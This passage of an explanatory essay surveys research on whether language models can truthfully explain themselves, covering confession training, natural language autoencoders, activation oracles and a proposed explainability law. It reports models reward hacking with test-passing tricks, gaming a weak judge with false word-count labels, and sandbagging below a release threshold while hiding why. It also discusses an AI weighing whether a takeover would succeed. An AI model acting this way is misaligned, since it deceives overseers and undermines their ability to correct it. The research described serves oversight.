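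Karvonen and colleagues also found no privileged access. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. Li and colleagues had found privileged access for hints with nearly the same pair of models. This advantage may be fragile, or models may need more training to show it across such varied behaviour. For now, the broader test gives little reason to think that a model trained this way predicts its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider would.

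Training also changes the model, so explanations that were true at the start may be false by the end. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's explanations can track these changes if enough of the training examples remain correct. When at least 70% of the examples matched Qwen3-8B's current behaviour on questions with hints, its explanations described the changed model better than they described the original. At 60% or less, they described both poorly.

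### Rewarding confessions

Experiments like these are hard to run on every task an agent performs. OpenAI has tried a method that doesn't require trainers to know whether the model misbehaved. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, called a confession, after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model can therefore be rewarded for admitting that it cheated without losing any reward it gained by cheating.

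Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might work even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The model does better by using the trick. When it confesses, it can easily prove that it used the trick by pointing to the relevant line of code. Honesty is then the better strategy whenever

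chance that the judge accepts a true confession > chance that it accepts a false one

One experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge got worse at spotting violations in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations.

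Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This seems to be a share of all responses, in which case the share of violations that go unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in 40% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, rather than deceit.

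A newer version of the training from 2026 made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour in most tests, but it appeared to do worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The model had been told that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline, but they matter for self-explanation because the model correctly reported what it had done and left out why.

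Confessions were also less useful for revealing influences on an answer, such as a hint. A monitor that read confessions was often worse at detecting these influences than one that read reasoning traces, perhaps because following a hint isn't usually a violation that a model would need to confess.

### Putting internal states into words

Another approach is to train one network to describe what is going on inside another. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two networks that start as copies of the model under study:

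1. The researchers record the model's activations, h, at one point in a text.
2. A verbaliser receives h and writes a short description of it.
3. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the original activations, producing an estimate, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the two.

Anthropic uses reconstruction as a substitute for accuracy because nobody can directly check what an activation means. The trained networks captured 60–80% of the variation in activations. Always guessing the average would capture 0%.

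The verbaliser's descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

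However, the verbaliser also makes false statements about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate substantial, and further training didn't reduce it. The verbaliser is more reliable on broad themes than on details. For example, when describing a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced these errors by rewarding correct statements about the text during a short final stage of training. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague, since a description can avoid errors by including very little detail. For example, an announcement about a Korean-language programme was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university.

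The improvements didn't make the descriptions more useful for identifying what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing collected 438 wrong answers that a misleading hint had caused and 438 that the model would have given anyway, and had a judge use the descriptions to tell them apart. Neither their new designs nor training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds made the judge better at this.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar result in experiments on ordinary behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change Gemma's responses. It rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a false one 81.4% of the time when given only the conversation, and 80.8% when also given the verbaliser's descriptions. The descriptions explicitly named the cause in three of 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)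 refers to this limitation in its title.

A description can mislead. For example, Gemma had to look up the goals of an unnamed channel on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and it chose the channel of a streamer called xQc. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped choosing xQc when the investigator changed that setting. The descriptions, however, suggested that it was thinking of famous streamers.

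Activation oracles, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced, answer specific questions about a network's activations. This is convenient, but the question may suggest an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as an ordinary reader would. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent.

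### Whose account is it?

A confession comes from the network that acted. Barak and colleagues note that this network can draw on its earlier activations as it writes, including reasoning it never wrote out, but they have not yet tested whether this makes its confessions more accurate. A verbaliser is a separate network whose output the model never reads, so it is more like an instrument. Li and colleagues also use a separate network, training a copy of the model to explain the original, and they acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

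*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives the model a small add-on trained to report honestly. Engineers leave the add-on off while the model acts and switch it on when they want a report, so training it can't change what the model does.

The difference doesn't affect whether an explanation is true. A company could equip a taxi with a driving network and a verbaliser that speaks to passengers. The taxi as a whole would both act and explain its actions, but the driving network would not be explaining itself. It would not be a self-narrator in Velleman's sense either, because the verbaliser's words would not influence it. Causal Self-Talk comes closer, since it trains an agent to act on its own messages.

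Separating the explainer from the model it describes can even make the account more trustworthy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser might report honestly on a model that would lie, because the verbaliser is rewarded only for reconstruction. But they warn that it could add its own inferences and so describe things the model never represented.

### What any account must leave out

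Even perfect training could not produce a complete self-description. An agent with N bits of memory can be in 2^N different states, and no description shorter than N bits can distinguish them all. A complete description of its current state would therefore generally fill the whole memory, leaving no room to use the description. Adding memory wouldn't help, because the extra memory would also need describing. Programmers have written short programs that print their own code, but an agent's full state also includes whatever it is working on at the moment.

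Spoken explanations have to leave out far more. A hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most

100 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 1,560 bits

A network with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits. Any explanation much shorter than that must fit an enormous number of different networks.

An explanation can still be true if it is selective in the right way. Three conditions seem reasonable:

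- Every factor it names made a difference to the decision.
- The factors it omits would not overturn what the listener can reasonably expect from it.
- The speaker does not present it as complete.

"I favour roads that were common in my training" meets these conditions for the taxi, although it doesn't mention the cameras or the steering. The remark about traffic lights fails the first condition. The sandbagging model's confession fails the second, because a developer who hears only that the model gave wrong answers would expect it to do as badly on the next test, when it might do much better if a high score no longer prevented its release.

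An explanation can safely omit different things depending on who is asking. A passenger may want to know whether roadworks would change the route, while a city official may want to know whether the taxi avoids poor neighbourhoods. A short answer that is adequate for the passenger could mislead the official. Barak and colleagues accept that a model might confess honestly when asked about a problem but not mention one that nobody thought to ask about.

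### Requiring AGI to be explainable

Peter McCluskey, who writes about AI risk, has proposed a legal requirement that AGI be explainable, as an alternative to pausing AI development. Other AI systems, carefully vetted by experts, would change the AGI's inputs and record which changes affected its answers, so regulators would not rely on the AGI's account of itself.

McCluskey's first example is a program that classifies a leather oak as a bush or a tree. Changing the image one pixel at a time would produce a huge and useless list of explanations. McCluskey asked GPT-4 for better features to vary, and it suggested the plant's height, the thickness of its trunk and the shape of its branches and leaves. An explanation would then give, for instance, the height below which the program would call the plant a bush.

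The second example is asking an AI whether it plans to take over the world. The answer might depend on whether the AI believes it would succeed. Investigators can't change that belief just by editing the question, so they would need to find it inside the network and alter it. McCluskey worries that developers might falsely claim to have found it, and that making an AI believe it would succeed could prompt it to try.

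McCluskey concedes that a law might also be so broad that it held back useful software, or have loopholes that defeated its purpose. People would argue over what counts as an adequate explanation, and nobody could guarantee that explanations were accurate. Systems whose answers depend on earlier conversation would be harder to explain, though users often want such systems. The requirement could slow AI progress or come close to banning it. McCluskey hopes it would slow dangerous approaches most, since systems that use inhuman concepts would be the hardest to explain. Still, McCluskey gives the idea only lukewarm support and thinks strong laws like this are not yet politically feasible.

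Later research makes part of the proposal look more practical. Karvonen and colleagues ran investigations close to what McCluskey had in mind for the leather oak, and each costs about $1–2, so a regulator could afford thousands. But they work by editing prompts, so they would help much less with a hidden belief about taking over the world.

### When nobody can check

A model may know something that its trainers cannot verify. Suppose an agent that manages investments sells a company's shares because of a pattern that no analyst has noticed. Training might have taught it to report what drove the decision, in terms people can follow, or might equally have taught it to give whatever reason its listeners will find convincing. If the trainers used only questions whose answers they knew, both habits would have earned the same reward. The habits would produce different answers only on questions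 the trainers could not check, such as why the agent sold these shares.

A model may learn to give convincing explanations more easily than honest ones. It already has to predict how people will react, whereas an honest explanation may require it to translate unfamiliar concepts into human ones. Trainers' mistakes also favour convincing explanations, because a trainer who is wrong about the cause of an action will mark a true explanation as false.

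The successful training results don't remove this worry. Plunkett et al. and Karvonen et al. showed that training can carry over to new cases, but they could only test this on cases where they could find the right answer. The argument for confessions also weakens here. A judge can easily verify an admission that comes with evidence, but if the model reports that nothing went wrong, the judge has to check the original work, which may be as hard as doing it.

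Reading a network's activations can sometimes reveal information that the network doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations, produced by a verbaliser, than when it read the essays. Its activations therefore contained information that it didn't use when asked directly. The researchers could check its answers only because they had a record of each writer's native language.

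Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means. They could confirm their explanation of the Russian replies because they could search the model's training data. A user with only the explanation could not have checked it this way.
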